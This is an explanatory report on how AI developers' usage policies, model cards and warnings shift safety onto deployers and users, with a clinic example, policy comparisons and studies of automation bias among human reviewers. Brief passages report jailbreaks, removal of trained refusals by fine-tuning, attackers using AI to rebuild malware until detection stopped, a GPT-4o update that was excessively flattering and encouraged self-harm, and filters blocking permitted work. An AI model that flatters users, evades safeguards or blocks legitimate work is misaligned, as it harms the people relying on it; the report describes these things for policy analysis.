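# Usage policies, model cards and warnings: how far AI safety can be left to users

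## What are usage policies, model cards and warnings?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train general-purpose AI models, which can answer questions, write text and operate software. No company can foresee everything people will do with such a model. Companies try to prevent some of the possible harm through how they build the model and the service around it. For much of the rest, they rely on published documents: usage policies (rules on how people may use the model), model cards (descriptions of what it can and cannot do) and warnings (notices that its answers may be wrong). These documents reduce harm only to the extent that people outside the company act on them.

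The *developer* trains the model and sets the rules for its use. A *deployer* builds a product or service on someone else's model. The *end user* types the request or receives the output.

A *usage policy*, also called an acceptable-use policy, is a developer's published rules on what people may and may not do with its models. Developers make these rules binding by writing them into their terms of service or model licences, as Kevin Klyman of Stanford explains in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), which compares the policies of 30 developers. A *model card* or *system card* is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its intended uses, limits and test results. The card is not an enforceable contract, and licences seldom refer to it, so listing a use as out of scope does not by itself forbid it. A *warning* is a notice, in the product or in its terms,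 that outputs may be wrong or unsafe to rely on.

### A clinic builds an app

Suppose a clinic takes a model that another company trained and builds an app on it where patients describe their symptoms and receive advice. The clinic is the deployer and its patients are the end users.

If the clinic chooses Anthropic's model, Claude, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* treats the app as high-risk when it interprets a particular patient's symptoms or recommends a treatment. A qualified person, licensed where the law requires it, must review each such recommendation before the patient receives it and must have the authority to change it. The clinic must also tell the patient that AI helped to produce the advice. The review rule doesn't cover general information, so the app could explain how asthma inhalers work with no clinician involved, but it could not tell a patient to double the dose until a qualified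 person had reviewed that advice.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) covers the same points in fewer words. It bars tools that give people tailored advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". It also bars automating high-stakes medical actions without human review, and the clinic may not imply that the AI itself holds a professional credential. The clinic is also bound by OpenAI's *Services Agreement*. Under the May 2025 version, the clinic is responsible for whatever its patients do through the app and must judge for itself whether the outputs are accurate enough for its purpose. It may not put protected health information through the service unless it has signed a separate healthcare addendum.

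What end users are told depends on how they reach the model. Someone who uses ChatGPT directly has accepted OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which require users to check outputs for accuracy before using them and not to treat them as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use*, a page of tips, adds that people should keep a human in the loop for important work. The clinic's patient has not accepted these terms, because they cover OpenAI's own services for individuals, and she learns only what the clinic passes on. Anthropic, however, counts the end users of products that integrate Claude among the "users" to whom its policy applies, while telling deployers that they need not name Anthropic or Claude when they disclose the use of AI, so a patient can be subject to Anthropic's policy without being told the company's name.

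Developers also describe their own responsibilities. OpenAI commits to monitoring use, giving deployers moderation tools, publishing what its systems can and cannot do, and hearing appeals. Anthropic runs detection systems and real-time safeguards that block some outputs. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to disclose their usage policies to regulators and to firms that build on their models but, as Klyman noted, does not require them to enforce those policies.

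The clinic's engineers would probably also read the model card. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two models that anyone can download. It reports that the larger one nearly matches o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on HealthBench, a test built from realistic health conversations. OpenAI hopes the release will make "health intelligence" more widely accessible. The same passage ends by saying that the models do not replace a medical professional and that OpenAI does not intend them for diagnosis or treatment. The encouraging claims and the disclaimer can both be true, but the passage gives little help in weighing them, so the engineers might be unsure whether the clinic should launch.

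### What a usage policy does

The most obvious purpose of a usage policy is to inform people who would follow the rules if they knew them. Klyman expects these policies to have some effect even when nobody enforces them, because most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy.

A usage policy also gives the provider grounds to cut off access. If Anthropic suspects a breach, it may warn the customer, slow the service down, or suspend or end it. Under its contract with deployers, OpenAI can ask the clinic to suspend a patient's account, do so itself if the clinic is slow, and suspend the clinic's whole service for a breach, without notice where necessary. Providers can take these steps even if nobody has read the policy, so a clinic that never saw the rule about licensed professionals can still lose its service for breaking it, if OpenAI notices.

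The last purpose of these documents is to allocate blame. OpenAI's contract makes the clinic solely responsible for all use of the outputs. It also includes an indemnity clause, which requires the clinic to cover OpenAI's losses if, for example, a patient's family sues OpenAI over the clinic's app. Consumer terms are similar. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms of six chatbot services as of November 2025. All six made users solely responsible for both inputs and outputs, and none explained how users could meet that duty when they can't see how the model works. One lawyer, in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, called OpenAI's revised terms "just a shift in liability" and doubted that they would necessarily be enough, which is for the courts to decide.

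These jobs call for different wording. "Appropriate involvement" is poor guidance for a clinic that wants to comply, because it leaves unclear whether a doctor must read every message or a sample each week. The vagueness is convenient for a provider that wants room to suspend a reckless customer, or to blame one afterwards. Anthropic's version, which specifies who must review and when, is more useful as an instruction.

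Some rules, even clearly written ones, require things a person cannot do. Klyman gives the example of restrictions on self-harm content. A vulnerable person who asks a model for advice and writes openly about her mental health may trigger the policy meant to protect her. Telling someone in that state to follow the usage policy would accomplish nothing.

Developers also use the policy to guide how they build their models. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which Klyman cites, describes removing some policy-violating content from the training data and training the model to refuse certain requests. These measures protect the patient even if they have not read any policy, model card or warning.

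### Design, guard, warn

The rest of this report distinguishes between user-side measures and designer-side safeguards. A *user-side measure*, such as a rule, instruction or warning, works only if deployers or end users act on it. A *designer-side safeguard* is part of the model or service, such as a trained refusal or a filter that blocks dangerous outputs, and works whatever the user has read.

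Safety engineers made a similar distinction long before chatbots. *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions*, by Laughery and Wogalter, gives the usual order of preference for consumer products. The manufacturer should first try to design the hazard out, for instance by replacing a flammable propellant in hair spray with a nonflammable one. If that isn't possible, it should guard against the hazard, as with a punch press that will not strike until the operator has a hand on each of two switches. Warnings come last. The *Hierarchy of Controls* from NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety, has five levels for workplaces: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and protective equipment. Versions differ in their lower levels, but according to Visual Expert, a human-factors site, all of them rank methods that depend on user behaviour below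 design and, to a lesser extent, below guarding.

A warning protects people only if they notice it, understand it and obey it, and some people are lost at each step. If, for illustration, four in five got through each step, about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) would be protected. A punch press that runs only while the operator holds down two switches, one with each hand, doesn't depend on any of those steps.

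Laughery and Wogalter show how the order can fail in practice. Most cars sold in the United States have front seats that recline almost flat, and the shoulder belt does not protect a passenger who is lying back in a moving car. Manufacturers could limit the angle, or fit a switch that stops the car from being driven with the seat down. Nearly all of them print a warning in the owner's manual instead, partly because they believe customers want the feature. Studies have found that most people are unaware of the danger. Similarly, the manual for a turkey fryer, a pot of hot oil on three tall legs, advises owners to keep children and pets away. A fourth leg or a ring around the base would do more for safety, at little cost. Laughery and Wogalter object only to using the warning in place of a safer design.

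They describe the fryer's advice as a warning that recommends a guard, and Anthropic's rule on medical review has the same structure. A clinician who checks every recommendation is a guard for the patient, but Anthropic's rule only tells the clinic to provide one, so it protects the patient only if the clinic reads the rule, understands it and pays someone to do the checking. The clinic could go further up the order by limiting its app to general information, so that it never makes personal recommendations. It could also program the app to hold back any message that mentions a dose until a clinician releases it. A line at the foot of the screen advising patients to consult a doctor ranks lowest in the order.

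Laughery and Wogalter class a doctor's prescription as a procedural guard, because the patient cannot get the drug without one. OpenAI once used a similar guard where it now relies more on rules. Until October 2022, according to the change log in its usage policies, companies had to wait for OpenAI's approval before launching applications on its models. About two weeks after ending that requirement, OpenAI also stopped requiring companies to register applications, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring for breaches. OpenAI still requires prior approval for a few uses, including national security work.

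*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that their systems are safe, applies the engineers' order directly to AI, saying that developers should eliminate the hazard if possible and reduce the risk if not. In the paper's own example, developers train models on human ratings of their answers to bring them into line with what people want, but some risk of harmful output remains, and users still find *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around the training. Clever wording can't defeat a mechanical safeguard such as a fourth leg on a fryer. Designers' safeguards are therefore less reliable for AI than for mechanical products, which narrows their advantage over warnings but, I think, doesn't reverse it.

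### What the user can see and the model cannot

There is still a good argument for relying on users, because a model often cannot tell how its output will be used. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary note about a deadline, while the harmful content is on the linked page, which the model never sees. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write emails at all. Similarly, they point out that a model does not know whether the essay it is drafting is a student's homework. They do want models to refuse to produce the few kinds of content that are harmful however they are used, such as child sexual abuse material.

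Other work supports the premise. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) acknowledges that the harmfulness of a model's action may depend almost entirely on context that nobody can see during development. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) criticises tests of isolated prompts and answers, arguing that safety in real use depends on who is using the system and why.

The clinic fits this description well. A question about the largest safe dose of a painkiller reads the same whether it comes from a nurse, a worried parent or a patient with failing kidneys. The clinic has the records and can tell these people apart. A developer that tried to remove the hazard on its own might have to block dosage questions for everyone, including the nurse. The most charitable reading of OpenAI's description of responsible use as "a shared priority" is that the clinic has some of the knowledge that safety requires.

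But knowing the context helps only if the person who knows it wants to prevent the harm. A phisher knows exactly what is behind the link and intends the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore rely on defences outside the model that don't depend on the sender's goodwill, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They also make an exception for overreliance on flawed models for medical or legal advice, which is the clinic's main hazard, and think it makes sense to study the model there. The clinic knows more about the patient, but the developer is better placed to measure how often the model gets medicine wrong and to train it to do better.

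Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. That seems right for the clinic. Its knowledge of the patient is a reason to give it some of the safety work, but doesn't justify the developer doing less.

### API access and downloaded weights

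How much the developer can do after release depends on how the clinic gets the model. One way is through an *API*, an interface through which software sends requests to a model running on the provider's computers. The provider can then filter patients' questions, check them against the usage policy and suspend the clinic's account. It can also repair the model for everyone at once. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found an update excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

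The other way is to download the model. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can copy the trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model without the developer. A clinic might have good reasons to prefer this. OpenAI says privacy and cost constraints make open models valuable in global health. But the developer can no longer see the questions, suspend an account or take the model back. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI could not have recalled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) both treat such releases as irreversible.

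The developer's own safeguards also weaken. A developer can ship a filter alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave it off. Refusals trained into the model stay in it, and will still work for a clinic that doesn't alter them. But a user can remove them by *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further on new examples. Casper and colleagues report that people have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models.

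OpenAI calls its gpt-oss document a model card rather than a system card because other people will build and maintain the systems around the model, and it warns that some of them will need to add safeguards to match the protections in its own services. An honest clinic therefore has to take on the filtering and monitoring that the provider handles for an API customer. The provider can still use its usage policy to instruct the clinic and try to assign it the blame, but it can no longer cut off the clinic's access.

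Some clinics will pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model and use it through that company's API. The host can then see and stop what the clinic does with the model, but the developer that wrote the usage policy cannot.

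## What do usage policies forbid?

Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026 and OpenAI's on 20 November 2026. Both ban sexual material involving minors, weapons development, fraud, monitoring people without their consent, and breaking into other people's computers. Few people would object to these bans, but it can be harder to tell whether a user has broken one. Sometimes the request and the answer are enough. Often it depends on what the user plans to do or whether someone else has consented, and the conversation may not show either. Other rules protect the company and its platform, and the evidence for many of those is in the company's own account records.

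Neither company sorts its rules this way. Anthropic groups its rules by type of harm, and OpenAI groups most of its own under aims such as "Protect people" and "Respect privacy". But sorting them this way matters for enforcement, because a provider can only act on what it can find out.

### Rules about content

The clearest content rule concerns sexual material involving minors. Anthropic bans sexualising anyone under 18, whatever the age of majority where the user lives, including in fiction and in roleplay with the model. This makes the rule easier to apply, since a moderator doesn't have to find out whether the user is really writing fiction. OpenAI bans such material whether or not AI generated any of it. Both companies report what they find to outside authorities.

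Klyman points out that content rules generally cover requests to produce forbidden material, not requests to classify it. This difference is also visible in the request. For example, someone who pastes in a hateful post and asks whether it is hateful breaks no rule.

Policies differ on sexual content involving adults. Anthropic bans explicit content altogether, as does Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). OpenAI's usage policy has no general ban, but it forbids sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content. This leaves adults freer but is harder to check, because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented.

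The broad ban also blocks harmless uses. Klyman gives the example of sex workers, who under such a policy can't make consensual images of themselves or have a chatbot answer clients, which might spare them some harassment. Bans on drug-related content can similarly obstruct charities that try to make drug use less dangerous. A narrower rule would spare harmless users, but it would be harder to check than a broad one because it depends on facts the developer doesn't have.

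### Rules about purpose

Rules against fraud have the same problem as rules against phishing emails, because a letter telling a customer to pay into a new bank account may read the same whether or not the account has changed.

Surveillance rules have the same difficulty. Anthropic bans tracking a person's location, movements or communications without consent, whether live or by analysing records collected earlier. It allows tracking that people have agreed to, such as fraud checks on a bank account. Suppose a user uploads a list of times and map coordinates from a phone and asks where the phone is at night. It could be the user's own phone, or it could belong to a former partner who is trying to hide, and even if the user says whose it is, the model has no way to check.

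Some rules state the forbidden purpose outright. Anthropic bans compiling dossiers on people in order to harass, intimidate or harm them. Four of Google's five rules on misleading content apply only when someone acts "in order to deceive". This wording protects satirists and novelists, but whoever enforces it has to judge the user's intent.

Weapons rules depend partly on the content of a request and partly on its purpose. Hardly anyone has a harmless reason to ask how to make a nerve agent more lethal, so the content is enough to decide most such cases. Purpose matters more for components, because code that holds a drone on course to a set of coordinates is as useful for surveying crops as for an attack. Anthropic's new text explicitly bans software for targeting and fire control, and the arming of drones. According to Teknofilo's *Anthropic prohíbe tratar con crueldad a Claude* (2026),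 the company added this detail after people tried to use its models to build guidance and control systems, and it wanted to make clear that the ban covers work on the code alone or on a single part.

A user's purpose sometimes becomes clear, particularly over a long project. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator, linked by the company to Russian espionage, who used AI to monitor whether security products were detecting his malware and to rebuild it until they stopped. A single request to modify a program would have revealed much less than the whole sequence. Rules about purpose can therefore be enforced against some users, though probably least easily against those who ask for little and don't explain why.

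### Scanning a network

Suppose someone gives a model a block of network addresses and asks it to scan every machine there, list the software each one runs, and say which have known security holes. Companies routinely pay specialists to do this, and criminals do it before breaking into a network.

Anthropic bans discovering or exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorisation. It allows legal security testing if the user owns or operates the system, has the owner's authorisation, or is working within an authorised *bug bounty* programme, in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI's single line on the subject forbids the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property", including "malicious or abusive cyber activity".

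Both policies allow an administrator to scan her own company's machines, and both forbid a thief from breaking in. They may differ on a hobbyist who scans a stranger's network out of curiosity and changes nothing. Anthropic's ban covers finding vulnerabilities, even if the hobbyist doesn't exploit them. The hobbyist has not destroyed, compromised or breached anything, so OpenAI's policy forbids the scan only if scanning uninvited is "abusive", a word the policy doesn't define.

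To decide any of these cases, the provider would need to know who owns the machines. Public registers show who holds many internet addresses, but offices and homes reuse the same private ranges inside their own networks, so those addresses don't identify anyone. The provider would also need to know who is asking, whether the owner has given permission, and what the permission covers, since a company might invite tests of its website but not of its payroll system. For OpenAI's rule, it would help to know what the user intends to do with the results. The request contains none of this information. The user could claim to be the administrator or paste in a letter of authorisation, but so could someone who is lying.

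Even genuine evidence can mislead a provider. One attacker in Anthropic's report, a suspected affiliate of the data-theft group ShinyHunters, claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, the attacker could have shown a provider real payments from the victims as proof of good standing. In another of the group's operations, an attacker worked for about three weeks through a stolen API key, the credential that identifies a paying customer. A check on the account would have led to the company whose key was stolen.

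### Exceptions

A provider that can't verify each request can try to vet the customer beforehand. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that its real-time safeguards may block work the rules allow, so it runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which users can apply for access with adjusted safeguards. For example, a filter may stop an administrator from scanning her own network even though the rules allow it, and verification is a way for her to avoid that block.

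OpenAI may let a specific partner do something that its policy otherwise forbids, after considering who the partner is, the proposed use, the safeguards around it and the partner's commitments to comply. The permission covers only that partner, use and set of conditions, and may require written terms. Both companies also make separate arrangements with governments.

Google says it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms. This is the most generous wording of the three, but the policy includes no procedure for claiming an exception, so a documentary maker can't know in advance whether she has one.

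For the network scan, vetting can confirm that the applicant is a real security firm. It can't confirm that the owner of next month's target has agreed to a test, so the provider still relies on the firm to stay within its permissions.

### Rules that protect the provider

Many prohibitions protect the provider's business or its control over the service. Anthropic forbids users from opening a new account after a ban, spreading forbidden activity across several accounts or paying with stolen cards. Users also need its permission to resell access or train other models on Claude's outputs. OpenAI bans using its models to train substitutes for them, partly for safety, because the new model can acquire the capabilities without the safeguards.

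The provider can enforce several of these rules more easily than the rules on fraud or surveillance. It has payment details and login records, so it can look for banned customers who return under another name. But it can't see what customers do with saved outputs, so a ban on training models on them is harder to enforce than a ban on duplicate accounts.

Some of these rules can also hinder safety research. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic forbids jailbreaking without prior authorisation. A researcher looking for weaknesses in a model's refusals sends the same prompts as someone who wants to exploit them, so the companies have a reason to require permission. But the requirement lets a company decide who may examine its product. Klyman cites a review of seven major developers, none of which gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. Klyman also cites an open letter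 in which more than 350 researchers and advocates asked companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately against safety research.

### Political campaigning

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree most plainly about politics. A volunteer for a city council candidate might ask for a letter in Spanish explaining the candidate's housing plan to the tenants of one district. OpenAI bans political campaigning and lobbying, so the request breaks its rules even if the whole letter is true. Anthropic allows the letter if it is honest, including about who sent it, and if the campaign hasn't misused the tenants' personal data. Google has no rule against campaigning itself, only against facilitating misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes in order to deceive.

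Anthropic's rules on political use were once closer to OpenAI's. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred businesses from using its models for political advocacy, for lobbying or to create targeted campaigns to influence elections. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), the company explained that broad restrictions had seemed right while the effect of AI-generated content on democratic processes was unknown, but that users had found they hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. The update narrowed the ban to deception, disruption of democratic processes, and voter and campaign targeting.

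The November 2026 text also drops the blanket ban on personalised targeting. Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior' toward its AI* (2026) reports that the ban could have blocked people from translating voter guides or sending ballot cure notices, which tell voters how to fix a problem with their ballot. The text still forbids deceptive targeting and misuse of voters' data, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* (2026).

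OpenAI's rule is easier to apply because a reviewer can usually recognise a campaign letter, though a student's exercise for a politics class might look the same. To apply Anthropic's rule to the tenants' letter, the reviewer would have to know whether the claims about housing are true, whether the campaign really sent it and where the addresses came from. If someone runs a network of fake supporters, OpenAI can also suspend them for campaigning, without proving that the supporters are fake.

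That convenience puts honest users at a disadvantage. Someone faking supporters breaks both policies and presumably doesn't care, while the volunteer, who would follow the rules if she read them, has to write her letter without ChatGPT. Anthropic's policy seems better at guiding people who want to comply, though OpenAI's seems more useful for removing people who don't.

### Thirty policies in 2024

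The disagreement over politics is typical of the industry, at least as of April 2024, when Klyman surveyed the 30 developers. Klyman looked for use restrictions in each company's terms of service, then in the licence of its main model, then in any separate document that either of these made binding. Klyman read each policy line by line and listed every distinct use it prohibited, treating two prohibitions as the same only when their wording was nearly identical. In a second pass, Klyman gave each developer a 1 for every listed use its policy named and a 0 for every one it didn't.

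The list contained 127 prohibited uses. Anthropic's policy included 69 of them, OpenAI's 46, Meta's 44, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi 6. Misinformation and harassment were the most common, each appearing in 26 policies. Child sexual abuse material or other harm to children appeared in only 21, political content in 9, and weapons in 7.

Klyman suggests that so many policies name misinformation because some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm. The count is weak evidence for this. All 30 policies banned illegal content, which in most countries includes child sexual abuse material, whether or not a policy names it. But much misinformation is legal, so a developer that wants to forbid it has to name it.

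The study's main argument is that such varied rules fragment the market. To measure this variation, Klyman calculated the share of the 127 uses on which two developers agreed, either because both named the use or because neither did. Amazon's cloud service offered models from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and several other developers, and Anthropic agreed with each of the others on fewer than 60% of the uses. Anthropic and Meta therefore differed on at least 51. Some of that gap exists simply because Anthropic named 69 uses and Meta named 44. Even if Anthropic had named every use that Meta did, they would have differed on 25.

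Klyman expects differences between policies to cause three problems. A cloud company that offers many models has to enforce many sets of rules, each perhaps needing its own filters. People who use several models in a day lose track of what each one allows and may break a rule by accident. And developers put less effort into training models to refuse things that few policies forbid. The worry about accidental breaches is less convincing than the one about enforcement, because it assumes that users would learn the rules if there were fewer of them.

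The table compares the three later policies with four from Klyman's survey.

| Developer | Policy as of | Political campaigning | Sexual content involving adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Allows it; bans deception and voter suppression | Bans explicit content |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | Bans it, along with lobbying | Bans sexual violence and non-consensual content |
| Google | December 2024 | Bans only misleading claims meant to deceive | Bans explicit content, with possible exceptions |
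| Meta (Llama 2) | April 2024 | No explicit ban | Bans content related to prostitution or sexual violence |
| Mistral (API) | April 2024 | No explicit ban | Bans content related to prostitution or sexual violence |
| DeepSeek | April 2024 | No explicit ban | Bans some types |
| xAI (Grok-1 weights) | April 2024 | No usage policy | No usage policy |

The 2024 entries are only a snapshot, because companies often rewrite these documents. OpenAI's change log has 14 entries since February 2021. The 2024 entries still show how much a developer's situation shapes its rules. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Baidu forbade users to generate content "subverting state power" or "overthrowing the socialist system". Klyman notes that these bans draw directly on Chinese regulatory guidance, which lists 31 risks that developers must prohibit. Mistral had rules for its API customers but released the weights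 of Mixtral-8x7B, one of its main models, under a licence with no restrictions on use.

One rule in Meta's policy for Llama 2 seems broader than its purpose requires. It forbade using the model in operating heavy machinery where there was a risk of death or injury, but did not define heavy machinery. Klyman points out that a robotics company might have broken this rule by using the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands.

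### What changed in 2026

Most of Anthropic's November 2026 policy changes clarify existing restrictions, according to Teknofilo. The company moved its rules on fake accounts and fabricated news sites, previously spread across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and misinformation, into one section that covers both commercial and political deception. It also added requirements for physical equipment that Claude controls. Anthropic says the more detailed wording on weapons and surveillance reflects how it already applied the old policy. If so, a customer who read the old text carefully could still have misjudged what the company would punish.

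OpenAI also presents its revision largely as clarification. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists clearer rules on training rival models, protecting children and teenagers, and high-stakes uses, and it incorporates the company's existing principles on national security. It also lists approval requirements for companies that give others direct access to OpenAI's models, but does not describe these as a clarification. According to Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the company's last update to its policy added no rules.

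One of Anthropic's additions, meant to protect its models rather than people, forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The rule is for extreme cases in which a user keeps up the cruelty with no discernible purpose, and it exempts ordinary frustration, criticism, testing and dark fiction, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026). Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status, but wants to take precautions that impose little burden in case they do. It will enforce the rule mainly by letting Claude end the conversation, which works whether or not the user has read the policy.

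## Does required human review catch the model's mistakes?

Both usage policies rely on a human reviewer where a wrong answer could damage someone's health or lead them to lose their home or income. Anthropic's rules for the clinic's app require disclosure and review by a qualified person who can change the output. These rules apply in eleven areas, including law, credit, insurance, housing, hiring and immigration. A reviewer needs training or experience in the relevant field to count as qualified.

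OpenAI bans automating high-stakes actions without human review in a similar list of areas. The 2025 text of the policy referred to high-stakes "decisions". The new wording also covers transactions and submissions, which matters now that software agents can move money or file forms. The policy doesn't specify who should do the review or how thorough it must be.

Anthropic has stricter requirements when its models control equipment that could injure someone, such as a robot arm or a drug pump. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and the equipment must stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. The equipment, or a controller independent of the model, must also enforce any limits on speed, force or dose. If Claude orders ten times the right dose while the nurse is looking elsewhere, the pump's limit still protects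 the patient.

The policy requires no such backup for written advice. It also waives the equipment rules when a qualified person reviews the model's commands before the machine runs them. This waiver makes sense only if reviewers notice bad commands.

### Paying an insurance claim

Anthropic waives human review for some decisions that favour the person concerned. Suppose a homeowner claims $4,000 for damage from a burst pipe, and the insurer has Claude assess the claim. If Claude recommends paying the full $4,000, the insurer may pay without human review where the law allows. If Claude recommends $2,500 or nothing, a qualified person must review the recommendation first. A recommendation to pay $4,000 with conditions also needs review, because a conditional approval is not "wholly favorable".

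Anthropic describes these requirements as protection for individuals, which probably explains the difference. An insurer that wrongly pays a claim loses its own money after choosing to automate, while a wrong refusal hurts a homeowner who had no say in how the insurer handles claims. The waiver also leaves reviewers more time to check refusals, where they can prevent that loss. It doesn't cover every favourable decision. Loan approvals, for instance, still need review, and a loan too large to repay can ruin the borrower.

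The homeowner's protection then depends on the reviewer. If she approves whatever Claude recommends, the homeowner is no better off than under full automation.

### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong answer because the machine gave it. Researchers first described it in aviation, and some have since measured it in doctors by giving them bad advice on purpose.

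*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one such trial, held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and was free to use or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors saw the original recommendations, while the other half saw versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. That gap is an average over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

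Part of that loss comes from lacking good advice, which the comparison group mostly had and the other doctors went without. Separating this effect from automation bias requires a baseline of people working with no advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline.

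Experienced reviewers catch more of a model's mistakes than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. They are surely qualified reviewers in Anthropic's sense, yet they misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

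Those studies used artificial errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each and left GPT-4's own mistakes in place. Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation gave the same answer as the model in 25% to 31% of the cases where it was wrong. Those who saw a ranked list of five possibilities matched its wrong first choice in 63% to 80%. Some would have made the same mistake unaided, so these figures are upper limits on how often the model misled them.

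Reviewers also reject correct advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in which a model checked clinicians' records and raised a red alert when something looked wrong or harmful. Experts examined 1,000 of these alerts and rated about 92% of the model's outputs safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of the encounters, and the experts judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

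Reviewers don't always defer to machines, and laboratory studies may exaggerate how much they do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers with no stake in the task. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker where experts did something close to their real work. That is encouraging for the clinic, provided its clinician takes the review seriously.

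### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers are a useful test because they already have a professional duty to check what they file. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) lists guidance from the American Bar Association and several states that directs lawyers to understand generative AI's limitations before using it for clients. A case invented by a model is also among its easiest errors to catch, since anyone with access to a legal database can look it up.

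Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions involving material that AI invented, mostly fake citations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported on 23 November 2026 that the database held 2,334 cases.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* does not track all use of AI in court filings, so nobody can turn the count of 2,334 into a failure rate. The database also omits fake citations that lawyers find and delete, and those that nobody catches. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

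The numbers have been falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, according to Robert. If that is right, people have fewer mistakes to catch, and the decline isn't evidence that they are checking more carefully. But the evidence on models is mixed. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall. The comparison ran up to GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced.

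Judges can change anything in a draft order, yet some have issued orders containing invented material. *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Dechert, describes a federal court order in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent appellate decision and attributed declarations to fictitious people. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool. The district court said the draft should never have been docketed, and in October 2026 an appeals court took the case away from the judge.

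This looks like a different failure from the one in the medical trials, where the doctors considered each case and the model swayed them. Here, nobody seems to have looked up the citations. Giving the reviewer more authority would not fix either problem.

In court, the opposing side also has a strong reason to look for mistakes in a filing, but a patient who receives advice that a clinician has approved probably has no one to check it again.

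### Can a review rule make things worse?

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do the job these policies assign them. The rules then do harm, in Green's view, because they make flawed systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors escape accountability. (Who is legally liable when a reviewer misses an error is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

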